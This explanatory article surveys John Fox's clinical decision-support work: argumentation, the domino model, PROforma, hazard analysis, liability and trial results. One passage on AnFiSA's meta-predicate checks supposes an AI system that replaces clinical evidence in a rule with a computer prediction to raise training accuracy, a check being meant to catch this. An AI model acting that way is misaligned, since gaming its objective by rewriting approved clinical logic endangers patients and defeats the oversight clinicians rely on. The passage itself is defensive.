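# John Fox on safety engineering for clinical AI decision support

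## Who was John Fox, and how do his systems reach a decision?

John Fox (1948–2021) was a British cognitive scientist who built artificial intelligence for medicine. His programs are clinical decision support systems, which apply medical knowledge to one patient's data and advise a clinician. They are also expert systems, which reason from facts and rules written by people instead of learning from data. These facts and rules make up the program's knowledge base. Fox is best known for a method of weighing reasons for and against each option, and for PROforma, a formal language for writing clinical guidelines that a computer can run. He also argued, earlier than most, that an AI system can reason correctly and still be unsafe.

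Fox trained in experimental psychology at Durham and then at Cambridge, where Donald Broadbent supervised his PhD. He spent two years in the United States, first at Carnegie Mellon University with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, and then at Cornell. Newell and Simon modelled human thought as the manipulation of symbols by rules, and Fox kept to that approach for the rest of his life. In *John Fox on AI safety*, a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he says he turned to medical AI when he returned to Britain in 1975. He worked at first for the Medical Research Council in Sheffield. Digital Health's 2021 obituary, *A tribute to 'inspiring, witty and pioneering' John Fox*, recalls his "early and famous clashes" in the journals over whether to simulate cognition with symbols or with probabilities.

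In 1981 Fox ran a programming group that supported scientists at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund. He persuaded the Fund's director to turn it into a research unit, the Advanced Computation Laboratory, which Fox built up over 25 years. His colleague Wyatt (2022) describes this in *Recollections of John Fox*. The laboratory's first large project was the Oxford System of Medicine, a decision aid for general practitioners. PROforma followed in the 1990s, and a book on AI safety, *Safe and Sound*, in 2000. In 2007 Fox moved to Oxford's Department of Engineering Science as a professor of cognitive systems engineering. He also co-founded several companies.

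### Reasons instead of rules

When Fox started, the model for medical AI was MYCIN, a 1970s program that helped doctors choose antibiotics. Its designers kept the medical rules separate from the general code that applied them, so a doctor could read the rules without reading the code. Bury, Fox and Sutton, in *The PROforma guideline specification language*, consider this a real advance, but report that such rules often work only in the situation they were written for, so moving them to another application is difficult and possibly hazardous.

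The Oxford System of Medicine, which Fox's team developed in the late 1980s with Oxford University Press and three general practitioners, by contrast held many thousands of medical facts and only a handful of general rules. One rule, which applied to diagnosis in general, proposed the possible causes of the patient's symptoms as candidates. The rules produced arguments rather than conclusions, and a separate step compared the arguments.

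An argument in Fox's sense is a recorded reason for or against one option. Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (1993), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, write it like this:

database ⊢ (sentence, grounds, sign)

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left. The database holds facts about the patient and general medical theory. The sentence is the claim at issue, for instance that the patient has cancer. The grounds are the program's reasons for reaching that claim: she is elderly, she has recently lost weight, and advanced cancers typically present this way. The sign shows whether the argument supports the claim or casts doubt on it, and how strongly. It is needed because an argument here may only lend some support or cast some doubt, whereas a sound argument in ordinary logic settles the matter.

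Signs can be words or numbers. The Oxford System of Medicine used four words: an argument could confirm an option, eliminate it, support it or oppose it. Fox and Krause (1991), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, set out how the system then sorted the options without any arithmetic:

- an option is *conceivable* if no argument eliminates it;
- it is *possible* if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it;
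- it is *plausible* if it is possible and no argument opposes it;
- it is *confirmed* if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

A cruder method is to count the arguments for and against each option and choose the one with the best ratio of pros to cons.

Fox and his co-authors also wanted a program to be able to hold contradictory arguments. In one example, its knowledge base states that cells normally stop growing at some limit, that a tumour cell is a cell, and that tumour cells have no such limit. The program can then argue weakly that a given tumour cell will stop growing and conclusively that it will not. It keeps both arguments, and the conclusive one wins. Fox and colleagues distinguish two ways in which one argument can defeat another. It may *rebut* the other argument by attacking its conclusion, or *discount* it by attacking something it depends on. Finding that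 the clinic's scales are faulty, for example, discounts the argument from weight loss but is not evidence that the patient is free of cancer. A program can then leave the defeated arguments out of the comparison.

### Why not use probabilities?

Classical decision theory provides a complete method for choosing under uncertainty. The decision-maker assigns a probability to every uncertain state of affairs and a utility to every outcome, which is a number for how good or bad that outcome would be, and then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Nobody in this debate, including Fox, thought the mathematics was wrong.

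His main practical complaint was that the numbers are often unavailable in medicine. Bury and colleagues write that precise probabilities are "seldom known" in healthcare. Utilities are just as difficult. A drug may be painless, cheap and easy to take at home, while an operation has a higher success rate, and it is unclear what single scale could measure all of these. Fox and Krause argue that where statistics are sparse, fine numerical distinctions between options give "illusory precision". They also make a more theoretical complaint that the classical method starts only after somebody has recognised the need for a decision and listed the options, which takes a good part of a doctor's skill.

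Fox's systems can still use probabilities as the signs where somebody has measured them. *The CREDO stack* (Fox, 2020), an overview of his life's work, describes a COVID-19 system called Pathfinder that combines some arguments statistically and others by weighing pros and cons.

Some evidence suggests that counting loses little accuracy. In a 1980 study, Fox and two colleagues used the records of about 400 patients, each with a reliable diagnosis of one of five gastrointestinal conditions, to compare a simple Bayesian program with a set of rules that contained no numbers. The Bayesian program calculated the probability of each condition from the symptoms. Both were right about 70% of the time, but the rules needed only half as much of the available symptom data. Fox and Krause also cite a computer simulation by Tim Chard, in which a purely symbolic system differed from a probabilistic one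 only for diagnoses with a prior probability of 3% or less. Chard concluded that the symbolic approach has no disadvantage as long as it can detect the less common conditions. That is an important qualification in medicine, because a rare disease may be the one that a tired doctor misses.

Another weakness of counting is that it can treat overlapping reasons as separate ones. Suppose an elderly patient has lost weight and her appetite. Each is a reason to suspect cancer, but she may have lost weight because she has stopped eating, in which case the second finding adds much less than the first. Fox and Krause define two arguments with the same sign as distinct whenever their grounds differ. Weight loss and appetite loss are different grounds, so a program that counts arguments will count them as two.

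A numerical example shows how much can hang on this. Fox and colleagues take two arguments for cancer, with invented strengths of 0.7 and 0.5, and combine them by a rule that goes back to Bernoulli:

0.7 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.85

That is the right answer if the two symptoms are independent. If the second merely repeats the first, the answer should have stayed at 0.7, and the rule would have halved the remaining doubt, from 0.3 to 0.15, on no new evidence. The paper explicitly assumes independence for the sake of the example and refers to a companion paper for a version that allows for dependence. The framework can therefore be repaired, but the repair needs statistical information about how the symptoms occur together, and counting was adopted because that kind of information was missing.

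The 1980 study does not settle the matter either. Simple Bayesian programs usually treat symptoms as independent too, so the two methods may have tied only because they shared this fault. Fox's format does have the advantage of recording its reasons. A doctor who reads "weight loss" and "poor appetite" side by side can see that they overlap, which would not be apparent from the figure 0.85 alone.

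### Round the domino

Weighing arguments is one part of a longer cycle, which Fox drew as a diagram with six nodes and called the domino model. It describes an agent, meaning a program (or a person) that observes its surroundings and acts to achieve goals. The nodes are beliefs, goals, candidate solutions, commitments, plans and actions, and each arrow between them is a kind of reasoning. Take a patient who is losing weight fast for no obvious reason:

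1. The weight loss enters the system as a belief about the patient.
2. Background knowledge turns the belief into a goal, which is to find the cause.
3. The goal calls up candidates, here the various physical and psychological causes of weight loss.
4. The system constructs arguments for and against each candidate, asks for tests where they would help, and combines the arguments into an order of preference.
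5. It commits to one candidate, say a gastric ulcer. A diagnosis is itself a belief, so the cycle starts again with a new goal: choose a treatment. This time the arguments concern effectiveness, side effects, cost and interactions with other drugs.
6. Commitment to a treatment produces a plan, and the plan breaks down into actions. The results of these come back as new observations, which may change the plan or even overturn the diagnosis.

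*A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) restates this cycle as ten "canons", or functions that any decision-maker has to perform in some way. The first eight range from forming beliefs to carrying out actions, and the last two are monitoring and learning. Each canon specifies only its inputs and outputs. The third, for example, takes a goal, some beliefs and general knowledge, and produces a set of candidates. The designer decides how a system gets from inputs to outputs, so a Bayesian program and one that counts pros and cons can both satisfy the same canon.

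Under the canon on commitment, an agent should commit when no further information would change its first choice. It may also commit when getting the missing information would cost more than a wrong decision. The second condition requires somebody to estimate the cost of a wrong decision, yet Fox's case against classical decision theory rested partly on how hard such estimates are.

The authors admit that, as an account of how people decide, the canons are too general to make specific predictions and so are "not falsifiable in the Popperian sense", meaning that no experiment could show them to be wrong. They offer the canons instead as a common vocabulary for psychologists, computer scientists and doctors. A working program built to this plan can therefore show that the plan is usable, but it cannot confirm the theory.

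### Mrs Smith's chest pain

The 2013 paper includes such a program, a simulation in which separate agents share a medical decision. Agent C, which has knowledge of cardiology, leads. Agent S has specialist knowledge of safe drug use, and a third agent supplies the patient's records.

Mrs Smith is elderly and has chest pain. Agent C infers a possible heart attack and sets two goals, to prevent clotting and to relieve pain. Its knowledge base contains two drugs that serve both goals, aspirin and clopidogrel. Both are easy to obtain, but aspirin is also cheap, so it ranks higher. Because a heart attack is dangerous, the program marks this choice as provisional, which triggers a consultation with agent S.

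Agent S applies the general rule that there is an argument against a treatment if it worsens a condition the patient has. Aspirin worsens gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining), and the records show that Mrs Smith has gastritis. Agent S therefore recommends clopidogrel. Agent C requests the reasons, adds the new argument to its store, and now ranks clopidogrel first too.

Fox and colleagues state that the simulation combines arguments by simply adding up pros and cons. The sum is easy to check.

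| Reason | Aspirin | Clopidogrel |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents clotting | +1 | +1 |
| Relieves pain | +1 | +1 |
| Easily available | +1 | +1 |
| Cheap | +1 | 0 |
| Makes the patient's gastritis worse | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

Aspirin and clopidogrel tie. Dividing up the shared reasons differently does not help, because aspirin starts exactly one reason ahead and the gastritis cancels that lead. To choose clopidogrel, the program must give the gastritis more weight than the price or use another rule for breaking ties. The paper specifies neither, though it mentions leaving out some operational detail. The four-word scheme of the Oxford System of Medicine would have favored clopidogrel, because it would rate clopidogrel *plausible* and aspirin, which has a reason against it, only *possible*. But under that scheme any opposing reason, however slight, has the same effect.

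The case was explicitly not intended to be medically realistic, and it isn't, since clopidogrel does not relieve pain. Without that reason, a plain count would put aspirin ahead by 3 to 2, even with gastritis counted against it, and every inference in the program would be as valid as before.

### From diagram to running program

For use with real patients, Fox's laboratory developed PROforma. Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996), in *PROforma*, describe the work of turning a published guideline into a program as two steps. First a designer draws the guideline as a network of tasks, in a notation that doctors can follow. Then the designer fills in a template for each task with the detailed medical knowledge. There are four kinds of task:

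- A *plan* is a set of smaller tasks that together serve some clinical objective. A whole guideline is a plan.
- A *decision* is a choice between candidates.
- An *action* is something done outside the computer, such as giving an injection.
- An *enquiry* obtains a piece of information, from a person or from a database.

The four tasks correspond to the domino. Its left half, which runs from beliefs and goals to a commitment, becomes the decision task, and its right half becomes the plan. Actions and enquiries connect the program to the world. All four are variants of one parent task, the "keystone", from which they inherit properties such as a goal and the preconditions for starting.

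The decision template incorporates argumentation. It has slots for the candidate options, the rules that generate arguments for and against them, sources of information, the information required before the decision can go ahead, and "commitment rules" that determine when to decide. A designer can set the commitment rules so that the program either only recommends an option or commits to one by itself. Pathfinder, the COVID-19 system, only recommends and leaves approval to a human.

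One of the first examples was a French protocol for breast cancer. It opens with a decision between mastectomy and conservative treatment. The conservative branch is a plan that contains surgery, a re-evaluation, radiotherapy and a decision about drug treatment. One of the drug options is six cycles of chemotherapy.

A diagram like this is ambiguous until somebody defines exactly what the computer does with it. Sutton and Fox (2003) do this in *The syntax and semantics of the PROforma guideline modeling language*. They give an operational semantics, which is an exact account of how the state of each task changes as the guideline runs. They also list the operations that an outside program or user may perform on a running guideline, such as changing a data value, making a decision or recording that a task is done. An arrow from one task to another means that the second cannot start before the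 first has finished. The PROforma engine, the program that runs the guideline, then starts the second task only if that task's own preconditions are met.

PROforma does not cover the full theory. Fox and colleagues wrote in 2013 that its engines could look up options in a knowledge base but not devise new ones, that the language had no specific support for monitoring, and that its standard did not include learning.

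Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006) give the most candid report of what PROforma was like to use, in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*. They built a web-based system for patients with high blood pressure, to run in six community pharmacies with an initial 250 patients. A pharmacist took the readings. The system then advised an urgent referral, or a return visit in two, four or eight weeks, or a change of medication, which needed a doctor's approval. The evaluation is based on the developer's notes and team discussions, and includes no measurements. Sutton, the developer, had been one of the main designers of the PROforma software they used, so the criticisms probably deserve more trust than the praise.

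Sutton and colleagues found that PROforma could express nearly all the clinical reasoning their project needed, and that lists of arguments made natural explanations for users. Their most serious criticism was that PROforma's diagrams show the tasks and the arrows but not the arguments or the preconditions. A doctor could see that the system sometimes sends a patient away for two weeks, but not under what conditions. This fits poorly with one of the language's original aims, which was to let medical experts inspect the logic for themselves. The team ended up drawing the guideline in UML, a general notation from software engineering, and translating it into PROforma by hand. This made the explanations harder to produce, because the decisions in the program no longer matched those in the drawings.

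They also found that PROforma ties each argument to a single candidate. A reason that supports one drug and counts against another has to be entered twice, and a designer who later corrects one copy may forget the other. Under plain counting, such a reason also shifts the balance between the two drugs by two points instead of one. The team meant the system's actions to exclude one another, and the part of the software that passed advice to the pharmacist was designed for only one action to be active at a time. PROforma had no way to express or check this requirement, so a mistake in the preconditions could have made "refer urgently" and "return in eight weeks" active together even if the engine was working correctly.

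## Why is a correct system not yet a safe one, and what did Fox propose?

In the pharmacy system, an engine that worked correctly could still have given dangerous advice. Fox had been writing about failures of this kind since 1990. By then expert systems were spreading in medicine and industrial process control, and the BBC had broadcast a programme about their dangers. Some were also calling for restrictions on unsupervised systems wherever safety was at stake.

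In *Safe expert systems*, an editorial for *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, Fox (1990) argued that AI researchers had worked hard on inference but neglected decisions. A program may correctly infer what is wrong with a patient, but its designers still have to settle how it chooses an action, including how much information it needs first and what it does when new facts arrive. Fox wanted decision procedures to be "sound yet flexible". Classical methods were sound, but they might need a person to supervise them in case something unexpected happened. A flexible program would itself do the preliminary work that classical decision theory leaves to people, and would revise it when new information came in.

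Fox's other demand concerned responsibility, because he thought a catastrophe whose cause nobody could establish was worse than a catastrophic error. A supervisor or auditor should therefore be able to examine the options, data, assumptions and conclusions, as well as the decision's goal and the justification for the method. A skilled supervisor should also be able to overrule the system where practical. In *Automating assistance for safety critical decisions*, from the same year, he summarized these demands as three requirements: soundness, flexibility and accountability.

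Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a study of Australian law, cites research in which clinicians disabled or ignored drug interaction warnings in 49% to 96% of cases. The systems were generally working as intended, but they issued so many warnings that people stopped reading them.

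### Correct and still dangerous

Fox's 1993 paper *On the soundness and safety of expert systems* distinguished soundness from safety. A system is sound if its conclusions follow correctly from its knowledge and data. Fox held that soundness is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, in Mrs Smith's case, if the fact that aspirin worsens gastritis were deleted from the knowledge base, the program would recommend aspirin without making a faulty inference.

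Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, write that a well-built system "working exactly as intended, can still give bad clinical advice". The patient may have an unusual combination of conditions, or the hospital may lack the resources that the advice assumes. Medical knowledge also changes often, much of it rests on professional judgement, and research regularly shows that an accepted treatment was useless or even hazardous. Nobody can prove that a medical knowledge base is complete or true, so developers can only check it for faults of form, such as contradictions and gaps.

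Prictor describes a scenario adapted from an American case report. A drug database sorts certain blood-pressure drugs into alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs with both effects. A software engineer wrongly assumes that the drugs with both effects also appear in the other two lists. A patient who has had a heart attack is already taking a drug with both effects. The guideline recommends a beta-blocker for any such patient who is not yet on one. The program doesn't find the patient's drug on the beta-blocker list, so it recommends a beta-blocker. The clinician agrees, and the patient dies of an overdose. The guideline was reasonable, the database was accurate by its own scheme, and the recommendation followed from the two together.

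### Rules about harm

One remedy is to give the program knowledge about harm as well as medicine. This was the aim of RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions), a three-year British project of the early 1990s. Tech Monitor reported its budget as £1.3 million. The partners wanted a general design for trustworthy decision systems, in medicine and elsewhere. Fox's laboratory worked on cancer care, while Lloyd's Register planned a tool for assessing the safety of ships and nuclear power stations. Researchers at Queen Mary and Westfield College studied how to represent general safety concepts, such as "fail-safe", in software. A law firm, Masons, looked into who could be sued if things went wrong.

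Cancer treatment was a demanding test because the dose of chemotherapy that works best against a tumour is often close to the dose that threatens the patient's life. Hammond, Harris and colleagues (1994) report in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* that a clinic might also use as many as 40 treatment protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. Before building OaSiS, a decision support system for cancer clinics, they reviewed many protocols with clinical and pharmacy staff and looked for general rules behind the specific warnings.

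One of these rules, slightly simplified, is to avoid action A during treatment B if:

- B is a necessary part of the plan;
- B has a potentially hazardous effect;
- A makes that effect worse or more likely; and
- A has an alternative without the effect.

Cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, can damage the kidneys, and so can the antibiotic gentamicin. The rule therefore means avoiding gentamicin during and immediately after cisplatin treatment. Another rule is to protect the patient from hazards that the treatment itself creates, for instance by giving fluids before chemotherapy that causes vomiting.

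In OaSiS the program suggested a treatment and the clinician could change it, so a human supervised the program, as Fox had asked in 1990. The program also checked the clinician's changes, using rules like the first one.

The first rule does not apply when there is no safer alternative, because of its last condition. That may be the right clinical choice, but the clinician then gets no warning from this rule. The rule, as written, also does not cover the period "immediately afterwards". Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their first version could not represent the order of events in time, and they were experimenting with a richer logic that could. This logic had separate symbols for an action that is recommended, safe, authorised, preferred or obligatory, so a program could establish that a drug is recommended and still have to establish separately that it is safe.

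The fuller study by the same four researchers, *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994), illustrates the benefits of combining informal analysis with formal logic. But OaSiS was still a prototype and had not yet had its first field evaluation, so this work shows that such rules can be written but does not establish whether they prevent harm.

Subrata Das, who worked on the richer logic, wrote *Safe and Sound* (2000) with Fox. *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001), a notice to AI researchers, describes the book's three parts. The first sets out PROforma, the second discusses hazards and how logic can help to manage them, and the third gives the formal treatment. Because their software was meant for real patients, Fox and Das wanted design tools with a foundation strong enough to provide "some guarantees of quality and integrity". They therefore chose logic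 programming, in which a program consists of logical statements from which the computer derives conclusions. By Fox's 1993 argument, such guarantees cover only part of safety.

### Effort in proportion to risk

Fox and Thomson took the rest from established safety engineering. They accept that the formal methods used in parts of the aerospace and power industries are difficult, that few people have the skills to use them, and that the expense could deter companies from making medical products at all. They therefore ask developers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and to spend effort in proportion to the danger.

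Developers would begin with a limited HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, which is a systematic search for the ways in which a system's use could go wrong. The result places the system at one of four levels, which Fox and Thomson offer as tentative:

| Risk level | What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Care based on the advice could cause a significant, avoidable hazard | The system recommends a drug that this patient must not have |
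| 2 | The advice causes no hazard, but the system may overlook something that needs attention | The patient has a separate, earlier condition |
| 3 | The system neither creates nor misses a hazard, but may fail to anticipate later problems | It does not tell other caregivers what has been done |
| 4 | Nothing that would affect illness or death, even with misuse | |

The levels classify mistakes by kind, not by severity. Overlooking a second disease, at level 2, could easily do more damage than recommending a mildly unsuitable drug, at level 1. This matters less in practice because the full safety process applies to levels 1, 2 and 3 alike. But it also leaves a scheme meant to be proportionate with only one firm line, between level 4 and the rest. The developer carries out the study and saves money if the result is level 4.

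Some measures apply at every level. Developers should write a quality plan, record all tests and their results, and have a suitable independent person approve the software before release. Fox and Thomson suggest searching the knowledge base automatically for contradictions, gaps, redundancies and ambiguities. Experts should also read its contents and try the system on standard cases, and users should have an easy way to report problems.

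Automatic checking has since become more ambitious. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a clinical rule uses the right kind of evidence. Their platform, AnFiSA, helps geneticists find which of a patient's genetic variants might cause disease. Each item of data carries labels for its purpose, its field of knowledge, its scale (such as a single variant or a whole gene) and the method that produced it. Whoever writes a rule declares which kinds of evidence it should use. The software compares these declarations, called "meta-predicates", with the labels before the rule processes any data.

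The check passes a rule that excludes variants found in more than 1% of the population if its author declares population evidence about a single variant. It rejects a rule whose author declares evidence about a variant but uses a score for the whole gene. Bouzinier and colleagues also imagine an AI system that replaces clinical evidence in a rule with a computer prediction because this improves accuracy on the training data. The check would reject the new rule too.

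This check has two gaps. Each declaration needs to match only one item in the rule, so a rule can pass while also using kinds of evidence its author never declared. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this lenient version because a strict one would reject too many legitimate rules. The check also ignores clinical correctness, so a rule with the right kind of evidence but a dangerous threshold passes. They call the method "necessary but not sufficient" for trustworthy logic, as Fox had said of soundness. No trial has yet compared error rates with and without the method.

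### A prescribing adviser, step by step

For levels 1 to 3, Fox and Thomson propose a separate "safety life cycle" alongside ordinary quality control. Developers use a full HAZOP to list the hazards. Each hazard creates an obligation, which the developers must meet in the design and then test. They record the process in a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that they have found the system's hazards and dealt with them.

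Imagine a program that recommends antibiotics to cancer patients with infections. The HAZOP team asks how it could recommend a contraindicated drug, meaning one that this patient should not have, and someone thinks of gentamicin and cisplatin. That puts the program at level 1. The team then looks for ways in which the hazard could arise, and the entry in the safety case might read like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
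|---|---|
| Hazard | The program recommends gentamicin during or soon after cisplatin, and the patient's kidneys suffer |
| Possible causes | It checks only current prescriptions; another hospital gave the cisplatin |
| Obligation | Recommend no kidney-damaging antibiotic in this period if a safer one would work |
| Design changes | Check all chemotherapy within a period set by pharmacists; make no recommendation until a clinician has confirmed the recent treatment |
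| Tests | Cisplatin today; a last dose just inside the period, and one just outside it; no treatment record; a patient who has never had cisplatin |
| Why this should suffice | The two changes address the two known causes, and the program passes every test |
| Remaining risk | The clinician confirms an incomplete history |

One test uses a patient who has never had cisplatin. The program should still recommend gentamicin for this patient when it is the best choice. This test is included because a program could pass most of the others by never recommending gentamicin.

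The developers of ATHENA DSS, which advises on prescribing blood-pressure drugs, worked in a similar way. *Patient Safety in Guideline-Based Decision Support for Hypertension Management* describes how they classified the possible errors and designed features to minimise them. The group behind Imperial College London's *Translational AI in critical care* now applies safety assurance frameworks to AI-based clinical tools.

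Once the program is in use, its supplier can restrict access to qualified users. A clinical audit trail records patient data, decisions and orders, and an operations audit trail records the program's internal steps with the time of each. If a patient's kidneys fail, investigators can use these records to find out whether the program ever received the cisplatin record. Fox and Thomson also propose guardian functions, parts of the software that monitor for hazards during use. In the antibiotic adviser, one version might flag a prescription for gentamicin when blood tests show failing kidneys, and a stronger version might block it. Clinicians may ignore a flag, as they do other warnings. A block is harder to ignore, but a mistaken one denies the patient a drug that they need.

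The last element is a safety culture. Fox and Thomson want everyone involved, possibly even the people in marketing, to understand that their work can harm patients. Employers could write the safety policy into contracts and assess staff on how well they follow it.

### Hazards that nobody foresaw

A HAZOP can find only hazards that someone on the team thinks of. The engineer in Prictor's scenario had foreseen a double prescription and wrote the program's logic assuming it would prevent one, but nobody foresaw how the database would list the drugs.

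Fox and Thomson concede that accidents can still happen even with full compliance with their scheme, since people may misuse a system or use it in situations its designers never considered. They therefore propose monitoring the system in use and recording near misses as well as actual harm. Prictor cites a case from Korea's largest acute care hospital where monitoring helped. The hospital introduced software to stop orders above the maximum dose of high-risk drugs, but researchers still found nine such orders. They re-examined the program, corrected an error and found no more, though nine patients had already been exposed to the danger.

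General safety rules help to some extent. In its summary of a later project on cancer treatment, CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes the "safety axioms" of Hammond and colleagues as a technique for dealing with unforeseeable hazards, which is true of new combinations. If a new antibiotic damages the kidneys, the rule about cisplatin will cover it even if nobody has considered that pair of drugs. But somebody must first have entered the antibiotic's effect on the kidneys, and a general rule, like a specific one, will miss any kind of harm that is not in the knowledge base.

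### Who is liable for bad advice?

Fox and Thomson could find no court decision on who is responsible when a decision support system gives bad advice. They studied the question informally with risk managers at Cancer Research UK, took independent legal advice, and concluded that a court would "almost certainly" find that the supplier has a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The supplier would owe this duty to patients and to clinicians who use the system in good faith, and the duty would probably extend to companies that sell a system developed by someone else. Many suppliers relied on disclaimers, such as a statement that the software comes "AS IS", but these would give them little protection. The best practical defence would be documents showing that the developer had followed an explicit safety process.

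Prictor is much less sure about the duty to patients. In the beta-blocker scenario, the patient's estate would probably win a negligence claim against the clinician, who should have checked the patient's medication. A claim against the developer would be harder, because medical software developers have no established duty of care to patients. The harm was serious and the developer could have prevented it by testing, but the patient relied on the clinician, whom the developer does not control. Prictor thinks a court is unlikely to recognise a new duty on these facts. The estate's clearest route would be a consumer law that makes manufacturers liable for injuries from unsafe goods. The estate would not need to show a direct relationship between patient and developer, but it would still have to prove that the defect caused the death.

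The two analyses differ partly because Prictor works through one country's law in detail, whereas Fox and Thomson drew general conclusions from informal advice. They agree on the value of records. Prictor also recommends telling clinicians how far they can rely on the software, when the developer last updated it and where its medical content comes from. This gives clinicians information they can act on, unlike a blanket disclaimer.

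Prictor's analysis is awkward for Fox, who wanted a skilled person to be able to overrule the system, because in that analysis the person's independence is a large part of what protects the developer from liability. A developer's duty of care would be easier to establish if the system forced clinicians to follow its advice. Clinicians, however, have to guard against errors in software whose workings may be hidden from them. Prictor therefore proposes that developers publish their self-assessments against the Australian regulator's safety principles, or at least supply them to prospective buyers. Fox and Thomson had wanted the program to include a summary of the safety case, with the full version available to any user who asked.

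## Did Fox's systems improve medical decisions, and were they adopted?

The first practical use of PROforma was CAPSULE, a program that helped general practitioners choose drugs for common conditions. In their review of trials of PROforma systems, *PROforma guidelines and care pathways*, Fox, Patkar and colleagues (2006) describe how CAPSULE took in a patient's data and suggested a short list of drugs, with arguments for and against each.

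In a trial published in the BMJ in 1997, 42 general practitioners in Oxfordshire prescribed for 36 simulated patients modelled on real consultations. The doctors worked with three levels of support. The lowest level showed an alphabetical list of drugs, the middle level showed a list of preferred drugs, and the highest level showed that same list and also offered explanations for the suggestions.

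With the alphabetical list, doctors ignored a cheaper and equally effective drug in a median 50% of cases. This fell to 36% with the list of preferred drugs and 35% when explanations were added to that list. A score for how closely prescriptions matched expert recommendations rose from 6.0 with the alphabetical list to 6.8 with the preferred drugs and 6.7 with the explanations as well. The explanations added no measurable benefit. Of the 41 doctors who gave their views, 36 found the system easy to use and 24 said they would be likely to use it in practice.

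This result is disappointing for Fox, who hoped that clinicians would check a program's advice by looking at its reasons. But explanations should matter most when the advice is bad, and the trial didn't test deliberately bad advice. The result suggests that doctors will follow a good list without seeing the reasons behind it, and they might well follow a bad list too.

The size of the benefit depends on the measure. The 2006 review reports that CAPSULE improved decision accuracy by "about 30%". This figure is probably the relative fall in overlooked drugs, from 50% to 35%. The prescribing score rose by only about an eighth.

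### Advice instead of a percentage

Risk Assessment in Genetics (RAGs) was a PROforma program for general practitioners whose patients worried about a family history of breast or ovarian cancer. The doctor entered the patient's relatives into a family tree. The program then classed the patient as low, moderate or high risk and recommended managing her in general practice or referring her to a breast unit or a genetics clinic. For *Computer support for recording and interpreting family histories*, Emery, Walton and colleagues filmed 15 general practitioners using an earlier version with an actor as the patient, and the team then revised the program.

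Emery, Walton and colleagues (2000) recruited 36 general practitioners in Buckinghamshire for the main trial, reported in *Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer*. Each doctor managed 18 invented cases: six with RAGs, six with pen and paper, and six with Cyrillic, an established pedigree program designed for clinical geneticists. Three experts had agreed on the appropriate management of each case.

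| Median result | RAGs | Cyrillic | Pen and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decisions, out of 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate pedigrees, out of 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Seconds per case | 178 | 203 | 124 |

RAGs and Cyrillic relied on the same statistical model of breast cancer risk, and the guidelines in RAGs came from that model, so this result does not by itself show that Fox's symbolic methods work better than statistical ones. Cyrillic gave doctors a numerical risk, while RAGs gave them a recommendation. Emery and colleagues report that the numbers alone, unless they were extreme, did not help doctors decide what to do. RAGs also had simpler screens and prompted doctors for missing information. Doctors using pen and paper could consult any guidelines they had, but only three of the 36 had the official ones in their consulting room.

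The doctors rarely ignored the advice from RAGs. When they managed a case wrongly while using it, the main cause was a data-entry mistake. A program that is sound in Fox's sense can still give unsafe advice if the data are entered wrongly.

Emery and colleagues also asked the doctors what an ideal program would offer. Referral advice came first, followed by family trees, then explanations and evidence tailored to the patient. In the CAPSULE trial, explanations had made no measurable difference to what doctors prescribed. Perhaps doctors like having an explanation available even when it doesn't change their decision.

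### Four decisions in one visit

RAGs and CAPSULE each supported a single decision. In a "triple assessment" clinic, a woman with breast symptoms has an examination, scans and a biopsy in one visit, and each result affects what the clinician should do next. In *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (2006), Patkar, Hurt and colleagues tested TADS, a PROforma system that advises on four linked decisions: the patient's genetic risk, the type of scan, the type of biopsy, and whether to discharge her, follow her up or refer her.

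Twenty-four breast clinicians each made these decisions for ten simulated patients, five with advice and five without. The screen always showed the patient's data and the options. When the advice was on, it also showed green ticks and red crosses, and clinicians could open the arguments and follow links to the evidence. They could overrule the system.

Clinicians departed from the guidelines at least once in 60 of 120 patient journeys without advice, and in 16 of 120 with it. The expert panel classed some departures as potentially critical, such as failing to repeat an inconclusive biopsy of a breast lump. These occurred in 16 journeys without advice and in one with it. In ten of the 16 without advice, the clinician then discharged the patient, so other members of the team would probably not have caught the mistake.

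These differences are large, and the comparison may have understated them, because the clinicians without advice still had all the relevant data laid out and had to consider every decision. But the cases were deliberately more varied than those in a normal clinic, which could have raised the error rate.

A bigger limitation is that the 125 arguments and facts in TADS reproduced the expert panel's recommendation for every decision in all 15 test cases, so its advice was always right by the trial's own standard. The trial measured how far clinicians follow correct advice, and they mostly did. It did not test how often the advice would be wrong for a new patient, or whether a clinician would notice. Patkar and colleagues call their results "indicative rather than definitive" until somebody carries out a full randomised trial.

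Four decisions are only a small part of treating breast cancer. In their 2006 review, Fox and colleagues count about 65 points at which a mistake could seriously affect a patient's treatment or safety. Suppose that each decision goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a patient gets through all 65 without an error is then

0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52

If each of the 65 decisions has a 5% error rate, the chance that a patient's care is faultless is 0.95⁶⁵, or about 0.036, which is one patient in 28. This is too pessimistic for a real hospital, because it assumes that every patient faces all 65 decisions and that nobody corrects an earlier mistake. Still, it shows why Fox's group wanted to support the whole course of treatment.

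### Following the guideline and helping the patient

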